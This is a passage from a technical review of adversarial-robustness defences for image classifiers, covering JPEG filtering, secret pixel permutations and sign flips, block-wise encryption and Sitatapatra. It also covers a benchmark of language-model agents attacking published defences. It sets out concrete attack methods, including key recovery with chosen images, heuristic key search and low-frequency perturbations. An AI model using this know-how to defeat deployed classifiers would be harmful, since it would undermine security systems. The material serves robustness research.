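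JPEG did keep about 15 per cent at the L2 budget, probably because its rounding steps are large compared with the changes that budget allows. At quality 23, common JPEG software rounds the coefficient for a block's uniform brightness in steps of about 35. An L∞ attacker can brighten all 64 pixels by 8, which changes that coefficient by 64 and always crosses at least one rounding border. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, allows a change of only about 2.3 per value. This changes the coefficient by about 18 and crosses a border roughly half the time. An attacker can concentrate the budget on fewer blocks, but then has to find the right ones.

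These measurements cover only CIFAR-10, and Rusu and colleagues did not retest low-pass filtering, wavelet approximation or soft-thresholding. There is little reason to expect these three methods to offer much protection, because an attacker can differentiate through all of them. Images larger than CIFAR-10's also give the attacker more values to change.

Adversarial training, which *MANI-Pure* describes as still the most widely used defence, does far better at the same perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a best robust accuracy of 71.1 per cent under AutoAttack, for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues. That list has only three entries, so the record may well be higher. At L2 0.5, *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 87.28 per cent robust and 95.51 per cent clean accuracy for the MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 network.

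At the L∞ budget, *VanillaBench* finds robust networks 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. JPEG at quality 23 lowers clean accuracy more, by about 9 points from the roughly 97 per cent of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and gives less than 1 per cent robust accuracy.

### Language-model agents as attackers

Most of this work follows a routine that an expert can describe in advance, so it is a natural test for language-model agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code towards a goal. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether such agents can break published defences without help. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 suitable defences with public code, and managed to run 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 cleaner implementations, similar to the exercises in hacking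 competitions, from a Google course on testing robustness.

An agent may receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended classifier, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, which is L∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The agent must return altered versions of all the images, and it succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages: run the classifier, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend the attack to many steps.

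The March 2025 version tested several models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, and produced a working FGSM step for 13 and a complete attack for 11. It often stalled where a human would turn to BPDA. In one case, a model wrapped the non-differentiable part in a block and gave it a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. Where gradients existed but were no use for an attack, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow.

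Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the conference version of the same work, added results for Claude Opus 4 and for an ensemble of agents:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The scores for research code more than doubled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, while those for the course exercises hardly changed. All the scores date from 2025, so they are best read as a lower limit for current agents. A successful attack shows only that the benchmark's version of a defence can be broken, since Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings. A failed attack is even weaker evidence about a defence, because many agents failed before computing a single gradient.

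The set includes at least two defences based on filtering. Feature Distillation is a form of JPEG compression designed for neural networks, and SABRE, from 2024, adaptively filters the image's spectrum and then reconstructs the input. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the accuracy of one SABRE implementation from 99.8 to 3.1 per cent and that of another from 87.9 to 18.6. A third stayed at 99.2 per cent, but only one agent produced an attack on it. None of the 46 papers proposes a transform with a secret key, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents would fare against one.

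## Secret pixel permutations and secret sign changes in the frequency domain

An attacker who knows a filter can include it in the attack. If the transform is keyed, the attacker lacks some of the information needed to do this, because they may know that the defender shuffles pixels or flips signs, but not which ones. A group at the University of Geneva developed this idea from 2018 to 2020. They began by shuffling pixels, which worked on handwritten digits but not on photographs, and then applied the secret changes to the image's cosine transform coefficients instead.

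### What a keyed defence has to hide

Taran and colleagues argued that earlier defences failed because the attacker knew as much as the defender or could easily learn the rest. A secret key gives the defender an information advantage, provided the attacker cannot work out the keyed transform by other means.

The transform should not depend on the data, because the attacker has the same training images as the defender and could recompute anything derived from them, such as a set of principal components. Drawing the transform at random from a secret key prevents this.

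A pixel permutation is secure only if the shuffled values inside the running system are hidden, because an attacker who can read them can recover the whole key with two chosen images. The attacker numbers the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit from 0 to 783 and writes each number as $256a + b$, with $b$ between 0 and 255. One image uses the values of $a$ as grey levels, and the other uses the values of $b$. After shuffling, the two grey levels at each position give the original number of the pixel that the key moved there.

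Taran and colleagues also preferred a non-differentiable transform, to obstruct gradient attacks. But the permutation they chose is a linear map, so anyone who has the key can differentiate through it exactly.

A fixed key has one clear advantage over fresh random choices for every picture, such as SHIELD's random compression qualities. The network can adapt to a single secret transform, whereas with fresh randomness it can only learn to do well on average over all the draws, as Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*.

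### Shuffled digits and the missing control

The 2018 defence applied one secret permutation of the 784 pixels to every image and passed the result to an ordinary convolutional network. The tests used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Taran and colleagues report classification error, which is 100 per cent minus accuracy. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack produced 100 per cent error on an undefended network and 8.64 per cent on the network with shuffled inputs. Shuffling raised the error on clean images from 1 to 3 per cent. Under FGSM, shuffling reduced the error from 92.1 to 18.0 per cent on MNIST and from 60.6 to 27.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

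The drop from 100 to 8.64 per cent may not be due to the key, because the attack did not target the keyed network. Taran and colleagues took adversarial images made against the ordinary, undefended network and passed them to the keyed one. This is a transfer attack by someone who acts as if there were no defence. The paper describes a much stronger attacker, who knows the design of the defence but not the key.

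Measuring what the key contributes requires testing the same images on a second network without a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2020) ran this control in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*. They trained an undefended network with the same design and data as the attacked one but different random starting weights. The table compares its percentage errors with those from 2018.

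| Images | Attacked network | Keyed permutation, 2018 | Undefended twin, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100 | 8.64 | 6.69 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L0 | 100 | 14.53 | 14.2 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 99.99 | 12.24 | 4.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100 | 12.12 | 11.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L0 | 100 | 13.48 | 11.82 |
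| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 99.9 | 12.55 | 11.59 |

The undefended, separately trained copy of the network made fewer errors than the keyed network under all six attacks. Retraining alone would therefore have protected these images at least as well as shuffling the pixels. This undermines most of the headline result, even though the comparison spans two papers and training details may have differed.

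The key looks slightly better if we compare how much the attacks added to each network's clean error. On Fashion-MNIST they added 0.6 to 2.0 points to the keyed network's error and 3.7 to 4.3 points to the twin's, so shuffling made the perturbations less effective there. But it also raised the error on clean images by 4 points, which cancelled the gain. On MNIST, the L2 attack added between 5 and 6 points to both networks' error.

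The weak transfer is unsurprising because the attacker ran the Carlini–Wagner method with the margin $\kappa$ set to zero, as *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* reports. The perturbations therefore only just fooled the attacked network and could easily fail on another. Taran and colleagues themselves noted that the attacks transferred poorly even without any special defence.

### A key of 6,413 bits

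Exhaustive search is hopeless against the pixel permutation. There are $784!$ ways to arrange 784 pixels, and Stirling's formula gives the length of the key in bits:

$$\log_2 784! \approx \frac{784\ln 784 - 784 + \tfrac12\ln(2\pi\cdot 784)}{\ln 2} \approx 6{,}413.$$

Modern ciphers typically use keys of 128 or 256 bits. The permutation even satisfies Taran and colleagues' stricter rule that the key should have at least as much entropy as the image. An 8-bit image with 784 pixels has at most $784 \times 8 = 6{,}272$ bits of entropy.

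Taran and colleagues want every installation to have its own key, so that each self-driving car, for example, would have its own classifier. But the same permutation shuffles every picture a car's camera takes, so an attacker can collect as many outputs under one key as the car produces. The rule is therefore weaker than the similar condition for a one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break as long as each key encrypts a single message.

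The number of possible keys is also a poor guide to how many an attacker would need to try. A permutation with two pixels swapped still produces nearly the right picture, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. Many permutations are practically equivalent on MNIST, because the pixels near the border are almost always black and swapping them has no effect. An attacker who has the trained weights could start from a random key and keep every swap that raises accuracy, which is how AprilPyone and Kiya tried to estimate the key of their own block-wise shuffling. Taran and colleagues are right that brute force is infeasible, but that does not rule out more efficient searches like this one.

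### Why shuffling fails on photographs

The 2019 paper extended the tests to CIFAR-10. Even on clean images, a single network with shuffled pixels misclassified 47.03 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the undefended network.

The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same detectors to every small neighbourhood of the picture, here 3 × 3 pixels. This works because nearby pixels in a photograph are related and an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. After a random permutation, the nine pixels in a neighbourhood come from all over the picture, so the network has to relearn what every position means. It can do this on MNIST because the digits are centred, mostly black and white, and differ in which pixels are lit, but a photograph of a cat has no such fixed layout.

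Taran and colleagues tried to make up for the loss by training several networks, each with its own permutation. They summed the networks' output scores and chose the class with the highest total. The table gives the error in per cent.

| Number of networks | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 2.83 | 1.73 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 8.85 | 4.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
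| CIFAR-10, clean | 47.03 | 41.47 | 39.80 | 39.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 47.76 | 41.82 | 39.59 | 39.04 |

Using more networks helped on both datasets because their individual mistakes partly cancel. On CIFAR-10, however, 25 networks together still made nearly twice as many errors on clean images as one ordinary network. Voting can remove random mistakes, but not those caused by losing the arrangement of the pixels, which affects every network.

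### Secret signs in one band

To remedy this, Taran and colleagues applied the key to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform instead of the pixels. They transformed the whole picture, whereas JPEG transforms 8 × 8 blocks. They first multiplied every coefficient by a secret sign, +1 or −1. They expected this to preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels better than a permutation, but the errors were very close to those for shuffled pixels.

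This is probably because the signs determine where the waves reinforce each other and where they cancel. Two pictures whose coefficients differ only in sign contain the same amount of each frequency, but their edges lie in different places. If all the signs are random, the outlines disappear.

What did work was to flip signs in only part of the spectrum:

1. Compute the cosine coefficients of the picture and divide them into four square bands of equal size. One contains the low frequencies in both directions. The others contain mainly vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail.
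2. Choose one of the three detail bands and multiply each coefficient in it by its secret sign. Leave the other three bands as they are.
3. Invert the cosine transform to get an ordinary picture again.
4. Train a separate classifier for each combination of band and key.
5. Add up the classifiers' output scores and return the class with the highest total.

For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 × 32 pixels, a band has 16 × 16 coefficients, so each classifier's key has 256 signs. This key is much shorter than the 2018 entropy rule would require, but $2^{256}$ keys are still far too many to try. The transformed pictures look grainy, with distortions in the direction of the chosen band, but a person can easily recognise their content.

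With 15 classifiers, five for each detail band, the clean error on CIFAR-10 was 19.2 per cent, lower than the undefended network's 21 per cent. Under the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, the error rose to 20.92 per cent. The next table compares these results with two controls: a version that deletes the chosen band instead of flipping its signs, also from 2019, and the undefended counterpart from 2020. All figures are errors in per cent on the first 1,000 test images.

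| CIFAR-10 images | Attacked network | Secret signs, 3 classifiers | Secret signs, 15 classifiers | Band deleted, 3 classifiers | Undefended twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100 | 22.42 | 20.92 | 23.28 | 25.09 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 100 | 25.72 | 23.28 | 27.08 | 30.71 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 100 | 22.8 | 20.92 | 23.27 | 25.42 |

The attacker again made the adversarial images on an ordinary network. Under the L2 attack, three keyed classifiers reduced the error from 100 to 22.42 per cent. The undefended twin reduced it to 25.09 per cent, which is about 97 per cent of the same improvement, so only the remaining 2.7 percentage points could be due to the defence.

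Even those points may not come from the key. Summing the outputs of three networks usually gives fewer mistakes than using one, with or without secret signs, and Taran and colleagues did not test sums of three or fifteen ordinary networks. In the 2020 experiments, the keyed networks also trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the undefended ones, and used a different optimisation method. The summing and the different training could also explain the lower error on clean images.

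Under the L0 attack on MNIST, fifteen keyed classifiers had an error of 17.42 per cent, worse than the 14.2 per cent of their undefended counterpart. Taran and colleagues explained that this attack changes a few pixels near the strokes of the digit so strongly that they stand out as much as the digit does. They suggested that a detector could reject such images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much more complex, the same attack raised the error by only about 4 percentage points.

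### Deleting the band instead

Taran and colleagues tested the version that deletes a band without any secret. They call it hard thresholding, although it sets every coefficient in one detail band to zero, whatever its size. It then adds up the scores of three classifiers, one for each band. A key could select the position of the bands, so that the attacker would not know which frequencies survive, but the experiment used the same three fixed bands as before.

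This public filter did almost as well as the secret signs. With three classifiers each, the errors on clean images were 21.1 and 21.2 per cent, and under attack the filter's error was 0.5 to 1.4 points higher. Taran and colleagues attribute this gap to the information that deletion destroys, and conclude that deleting coefficients might also serve as a defence.

These experiments could not detect a benefit of secrecy. If removing a band gives nearly the same results as scrambling it with a secret key, the key adds little protection against these particular attacks. The classifiers may have learned to give the scrambled band little weight, in which case flipping the signs works much like a filter. An informed attacker can get past the version that deletes the band by applying the gradient calculation for projections to all three classifiers at once.

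### Sign flipping preserves every perturbation's length

Unlike deleting, sign flipping does not weaken a perturbation even slightly. Write $W$ for the matrix of the cosine transform, whose rows are orthonormal, and $S$ for a diagonal matrix with the secret signs in the chosen band and +1 everywhere else. The keyed transform is

$$T = W^{T} S\, W.$$

Since $S$ is symmetric and $S^2 = I$,

$$T^{T}T = W^{T} S\, W W^{T} S\, W = W^{T} S^{2}\, W = I.$$

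This makes $T$ an orthogonal map, so it preserves all L2 lengths and angles. It is also its own inverse, since flipping the same signs twice restores the picture. For an attacked picture,

$$T(x+\delta) = Tx + T\delta, \qquad \|T\delta\|_2 = \|\delta\|_2.$$

These transforms preserve the length of the attacker's perturbation. Unlike a projection, they also leave every direction available, so an attacker with the weights and the key loses nothing. If $u$ is the shortest change that makes the classifier mislabel the transformed picture $Tx$, then adding $Tu$ to the original picture $x$ has the same effect, because $T(Tu) = u$, and $Tu$ has the same length as $u$. The only restriction is that the pixel values must stay in range.

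The transform itself therefore adds no robustness against an L2 attack. A single classifier defended in this way gets its robustness only from training and from the attacker not knowing the signs. Gradients cannot flow back to the picture without the key, though Taran and colleagues attribute this to the transform. With the key, the gradient is $Tg$, where $g$ is the classifier's gradient at $Tx$, and it has the same length as $g$.

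The other two norms can change. In the basis for four pixels used earlier, flipping the sign of $b_2$ turns a perturbation of (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, −2, 2, 2). Both have an L2 length of 4, but the largest change falls from 4 to 2 and the number of changed pixels rises from one to four. The map is its own inverse, so it also turns (2, −2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). An attacker with an L∞ budget could use this to concentrate many small changes on one pixel. A pixel permutation is also orthogonal, but it preserves all three norms because it only moves the changes around.

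The same property explains why recognition can survive the transform. Sign flipping preserves the distances between pictures, so classes that a suitable classifier can separate remain separable in principle. But shuffling pixels also preserves these distances, and the networks that used shuffled pixels failed on photographs. Whether a convolutional network can still find local patterns matters more than the distances between pictures.

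### More classifiers, a pre-filter and a secret selection

Taran and colleagues named the system with several keyed classifiers "key-based diversified aggregation" and developed it further in two papers. *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) adds a filter in front of the system. The filter replaces a pixel with the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood if the pixel differs from the neighbourhood's median by more than a threshold.

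They then tested the system with OnePixel, a query attack that changes one, three or five pixels. It creates many candidate changes, combines the most successful ones and repeats. This time the attacker attacked the defended system directly but knew nothing about it. With five pixels changed, an undefended VGG16 network had an error of 79.02 per cent on CIFAR-10. Nine keyed classifiers of the same design had an error of 9.1 per cent, close to their 8.9 per cent error on unaltered images.

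That is the most impressive result in the series, and it does not depend on transfer. But a filter that replaces isolated, conspicuous pixels is well suited to an attack that creates them, and it needs no key. Taran and colleagues did not test the filter alone, though the Carlini–Wagner tests show its effect indirectly. On MNIST with three classifiers, the error under the L0 attack fell from 19.3 to 7.27 per cent when the filter was added. On CIFAR-10, the error under the L2 attack was 22.42 per cent with or without it. An attacker who knew the filter's threshold could keep each change below it.

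The 2020 paper also used a key to select which of the trained classifiers to include in the sum. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* presents this as a combinatorial problem for the attacker, who has to guess the selection. With few classifiers there are few possible selections, only 126 for five out of nine. The attacker also does not need to guess, because a perturbation that lowers the average score of the correct class over all nine classifiers will probably work on most selections of five. This is the same idea as averaging over random transforms. Random selection slightly increased the errors, more with three classifiers than with seven.

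The new PGD test was too weak to reveal much. PGD raised the error of the undefended VGG16 network from 10.7 to only 16.1 per cent, and that of an undefended ResNet-18 network from 9.5 to 17.9 per cent. At the standard budgets, PGD should leave an undefended CIFAR-10 network with almost no accuracy, as it did with the PCA-filtered networks that Rusu and colleagues tested. Taran and colleagues report that nine keyed classifiers had an error of 11 per cent on the VGG16 images, but most of those images had not fooled the original target.

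One experiment came closer to testing the attacker that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. The attacker knew the whole design, trained a similar system with different keys, attacked that copy and tried the resulting images on the defender's system. With nine VGG16 classifiers, the defender's error was 10.3 to 10.8 per cent on these images, compared with 10.5 per cent on clean ones. This is weak evidence that the key matters, because the attack was again OnePixel, which had barely affected the defended system even when aimed at it directly. The images may hardly have fooled the attacker's own copy, in which case there was no successful attack to transfer.

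None of the papers in the series includes a strong gradient attack on such a copy, which would have been the obvious test. The attacker has all the keys of the copy, and every step in it is differentiable except the pre-filter, where the attacker can use BPDA. The papers also don't include an attacker who has the trained weights but not the key. Later researchers tried both approaches on other keyed defences.

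Taran and colleagues also argued that using several classifiers demands more effort from the attacker than from the defender, because the attacker has to fool most of them at once. This advantage is modest, since computing a gradient through fifteen classifiers takes only fifteen times as much work as through one, and the defender also has to train all fifteen and run them on every picture. In cryptography, by contrast, each additional bit of the key doubles the work of an exhaustive search while hardly slowing the owner down. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* does not estimate how hard it is to learn or bypass the keyed transform, leaving that to future work.

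### The band that no key touches

Every classifier in these systems receives the low frequencies unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the low band contains a quarter of all coefficients, 256 for each colour channel, and most of what makes a photograph recognisable. If a perturbation $\delta$ consists only of patterns from this band, then

$$T_k\,\delta = \delta \quad \text{for every key } k.$$

An attacker who knows none of the secret signs can therefore still know exactly what such a perturbation will look like when it reaches each of the defender's classifiers. In the example with four pixels, suppose the secret signs apply only to the fine patterns $b_3$ and $b_4$. The perturbation (2, 2, −2, −2) then passes unchanged under all four possible keys. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* asserts that an attacker cannot fool all the classifiers with a single perturbation, but there is no reason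 in the design for a low-frequency one to fail.

Other perturbations also survive better than the word "secret" suggests. Each classifier flips signs in only one band, so a perturbation confined to the vertical band reaches the classifiers for the horizontal and diagonal bands intact. The cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and $T\delta$ measures how far the transform turns a perturbation. It is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two are at right angles. Let $s_L$ be the share of the squared length of $\delta$ that lies in the low band. Random signs make the contribution of the flipped band zero on average, so the mean cosine over all keys and the three detail bands is

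$$1 - \frac{1 - s_L}{3} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{s_L}{3}.$$

For a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies, $s_L$ is a quarter and the mean cosine is 0.75. The mean cosine is at least two thirds for any perturbation. A random permutation of the pixels would bring it close to zero for most perturbations, so shuffling hides far more from the attacker, but it also hides far more from the classifier.

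To exploit the low band, an attacker could train a few classifiers with invented keys, compute their gradients, keep only the low-frequency part and take many small steps. No attack of this kind on the Geneva scheme seems to have been published. Taran and colleagues tried FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, PGD and OnePixel, but did not restrict any to low frequencies. The attack might fail, because the attacker's classifiers would still differ from the defender's in their weights, and Maiya and colleagues found ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to be most sensitive to high frequencies. But the low band reaches up to half of the highest frequency in each direction, so the attacker can change 768 coefficients in every picture.

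## Block-wise image encryption and keys inside the network

Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph hides a lot from the attacker but destroys the layout that a convolutional network relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya, at Tokyo Metropolitan University, therefore scrambled only the contents of small blocks and left the blocks in place. They took the idea from perceptual image encryption, which scrambles pictures for privacy while still letting a network learn from them.

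### One key for every block

The scheme has five steps:

1. Cut the picture into blocks of $M \times M$ pixels. With $M = 4$, a CIFAR-10 picture gives 64 blocks.
2. Write each block as a list of numbers. A 4 × 4 block has 48, because each pixel has three colour values.
3. Generate one pattern from the secret key and apply it to every block.
4. Put the transformed blocks back in their original positions.
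5. Train an ordinary network on the transformed pictures, and transform every incoming picture with the same key.

AprilPyone and Kiya tried three transforms for the third step. Pixel shuffling reorders the 48 numbers, which mixes colours as well as positions. Bit flipping selects half of the positions and replaces each value $v$ there with $255 - v$. FFX encryption also selects half of the positions, but replaces each value there with a number from 0 to 999 from a lookup table. The table comes from a format-preserving cipher, which turns three-digit numbers into other three-digit numbers, and the table depends on a password as well as the key.

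If a block has the four values 120, 200, 30 and 90, shuffling might turn it into 30, 120, 90 and 200. Flipping the first and last values gives 135, 200, 30 and 165, while encrypting them with FFX might give 417, 200, 30 and 806. Shuffling and flipping preserve the size of a perturbation in all three norms, but FFX does not. The table entries for 120 and 121 are unrelated, so changing a pixel value by one can change its encrypted value by a large amount.

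The transform changes every block in the same way, so a block of fur comes out the same wherever it occurs. The blocks also keep their places, so a cat's ears are still above its eyes, and only the arrangement within each block is lost. With 4 × 4 shuffling, AprilPyone and Kiya's network classified 91.84 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 65.16 per cent when they shuffled the whole picture, as Taran and colleagues had done. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.41 and 9.99 per cent.

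### Block size and key length

For a 4 × 4 colour block, the number of possible shuffles is

$$48! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{61}, \qquad \log_2 48! \approx 203 \text{ bits}.$$

Bit flipping has far fewer keys because each key only selects 24 of 48 positions. This allows $\binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13}$ choices, or about 45 bits. The same count applies to the positions in FFX. The table shows how key length and performance on CIFAR-10 change with block size. Each pair gives clean accuracy and the success rate of PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

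| Block | Key for shuffling | Key for flipping or FFX | Shuffling | Flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 29 bits | 10 bits | 94.45 / 9.80 | 95.32 / 9.62 | 93.67 / 1.77 |
| 4 × 4 | 203 bits | 45 bits | 91.84 / 3.30 | 93.41 / 4.64 | 92.30 / 1.96 |
| 8 × 8 | 1,184 bits | 188 bits | 85.12 / 4.00 | 91.54 / 84.34 | 91.99 / 1.41 |
| 16 × 16 | 6,259 bits | 763 bits | 76.22 / 3.42 | 92.68 / 98.98 | 91.38 / 1.60 |

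AprilPyone and Kiya recommend 4 × 4 blocks. With 2 × 2 blocks there are only 924 ways to choose the flipped positions, so an attacker who has the model's weights could try them all. With larger blocks, models that use shuffling are less accurate.

With flipping, larger blocks lengthen the key but give almost no protection. AprilPyone and Kiya do not explain why. The network may have been unable to learn such a large pattern and instead learned to recognise pictures under almost any pattern of flips. If so, an attacker's wrong key would work nearly as well as the right one.

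### The reported accuracy and the wrong key behind it

The main results are for FFX with 4 × 4 blocks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.30 per cent on clean images and 91.48 per cent under PGD at 8/255. On ImageNet, it was 72.18 and 71.43 per cent. Undefended networks reached 95.45 and 73.70 per cent on clean images, so the defence seemed to lower clean accuracy only slightly. It also seemed to stop nearly every attack.

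The attacker in these tests had the trained weights and knew the algorithm, but ran PGD with their own key. AprilPyone and Kiya say that a network works well only with the key used to train it, so the attacker was computing gradients for a system that already misclassified many clean images. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent of images in all the tests with 4 × 4 blocks, probably because it doesn't change an image that the system already misclassifies.

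In the query attacks, too, the attacker could only query the model with the wrong key. AprilPyone and Kiya ran OnePixel and two attacks that learn from many slightly altered copies of an image, SPSA and NATTACK. Their threat model explicitly excludes access to any output computed with the correct key.

Whether this is realistic depends on who holds the key. AprilPyone and Kiya describe two arrangements. In the first, which they suggest for self-driving cars, the provider stores the key and applies it to every picture. Anyone who can submit a picture and see the result then gets an output under the right key. In the second, which they suggest for online image-recognition services, users supply the key with each request. This prevents outsiders from getting useful outputs, but it doesn't stop a customer who decides to attack the system.

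### AprilPyone and Kiya's adaptive attacks

AprilPyone and Kiya also designed attacks specifically to target their defence. The table gives success rates in per cent for 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Shuffling | Flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random key, one image | guesses keys until the model classifies one image correctly | 3.80 | 3.50 | 1.70 |
| Random key, batch | tests guessed keys on a batch of images | 4.45 | 3.82 | 1.23 |
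| Heuristic key search | improves a guessed key step by step | 3.70 | 77.76 | 3.27 |
| Inverse transformation | perturbs the transformed image, then undoes the transform with the estimated key | 3.87 | 78.22 | – |
| Averaging over keys | adds up PGD gradients for 30 keys | 1.70 | 1.58 | 5.24 |
| Substitute model | trains a network with another key and transfers the attack | 5.07 | 1.49 | 6.41 |

The random search on one image allows up to 20,000 queries but will usually stop much earlier. With ten classes, a wrong key produces the right label about one time in ten if the model's predictions are close to random, so the attacker is likely to accept a useless key after about ten guesses.

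In the heuristic search, an attacker who has the model's weights swaps two key entries at a time and keeps each swap that improves accuracy on a batch of 128 images. For bit flipping, this found a key good enough to attack more than three quarters of the images. That result undermines AprilPyone and Kiya's claim that nobody can extract the key from the model. The flipping key is easy to search for because each correctly guessed position can improve accuracy even when others are wrong.

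FFX resisted the same search, but the test may have been unfair to the attacker. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, reasoning that the encrypted numbers always have three digits. But a different password produces a different lookup table, and with the wrong table, the accuracy may hardly improve even when the attacker finds the right positions.

Averaging over 30 keys suits a defence that draws a new key for every picture. Here the key is fixed, and the attacker averages gradients from a network that works with none of the 30 keys. A more sensible attack would train several substitute networks, each with its own key, and average their gradients. The substitute attack in the table is closer to this and needs neither the key nor the protected weights, but AprilPyone and Kiya describe it with only one substitute network.

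An earlier version of the defence, in AprilPyone and Kiya's *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), used only shuffling. To attack it, they shuffled each image with a guessed key, ran PGD on the result and reversed the shuffle. Accuracy under this attack was 89.66 per cent at 8/255 and 61.60 per cent at 32/255. At the larger budget, giving ordinary 20-step PGD a random starting point lowered accuracy from 84.72 to 66.45 per cent, so much of the damage probably came from noise rather than a useful gradient.

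Better-designed attacks later got past block-wise shuffling without the key. Replacing a stolen key also means retraining the network.

### Sitatapatra: stopping attacks from spreading

Keys can also go inside the network. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, start with a manufacturer whose cameras all run the same network. An attacker can buy a cheap home camera, compute perturbations on it and use them against a camera in a bank vault. If the two cameras have different keys, the perturbations should no longer transfer. Shumailov and colleagues accept that an attacker can still fool the camera they bought.

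Sitatapatra adds a detector and a guard to each convolutional layer. The detector evaluates a secret polynomial at every output $x$ of the layer and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. During training, a penalty discourages outputs that would trigger the alarm, and Shumailov and colleagues tuned each model to give false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of clean images. The guard strengthens some of the layer's channels and weakens others, using random factors generated from the key.

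The two keys in the main experiments were

$$2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3.$$

The layers set negative outputs to zero, so the first condition means $x < 0.28$ and the second means $x < 10.9$. In the detector, each key therefore acts only as an upper limit on the outputs, and many polynomials give almost the same limit. Another key, $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$, allows outputs up to 0.22. Shumailov and colleagues found that perturbations made on a network with this key were almost as damaging to the network with the 0.28 limit.

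The next table shows how transferred perturbations affected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the target's accuracy, first for a pair of ordinary networks and then for a pair with different keys.

| Attack | Ordinary pair | Keyed pair | Detected by keyed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.02 | 50.2% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 88.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |
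| PGD, 50 steps | not reported | 60.9% | 0.3% |

The keys helped moderately against FGSM. Under DeepFool, accuracy was lower with keys than without, though the perturbations against the keyed network were about five times as long. On ResNet-18, the detector caught over 95 per cent of only the Carlini–Wagner images, although Shumailov and colleagues claim that rate for all adversarial images. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an L2 length of about 10, equivalent to moving every colour value by 46 of its 255 steps. The detector missed nearly all the much smaller PGD perturbations.

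Sitatapatra adds between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent to the computation needed to classify a picture. The main burden of adding a new key is training. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a separate key for each bank and a few dozen for the mass market, but consider it impractical to give every cheap camera its own key.

Different keys may also help to identify which device an attacker used. Given adversarial images made on four keyed networks, a simple classifier identified the right network for 72 per cent of FGSM images and 40 per cent of images from a mixture of attacks, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

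### Encrypted patch embeddings

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, are easier to adapt to a key. They cut the picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and multiply the values in each patch by a matrix called the patch embedding. This turns the patch into a vector, which the rest of the network processes. If the encrypted blocks coincide with the patches, the network can adapt to a key largely by changing this matrix.

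In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) retrained only the patch embedding and the final classification layer of a public ImageNet ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also starts with a patch embedding. The key, the new embedding and the final layer are secret, but the attacker knows the layers between them. Each new key requires one pass through the ImageNet training data. MaungMaung is listed as AprilPyone in the earlier papers.

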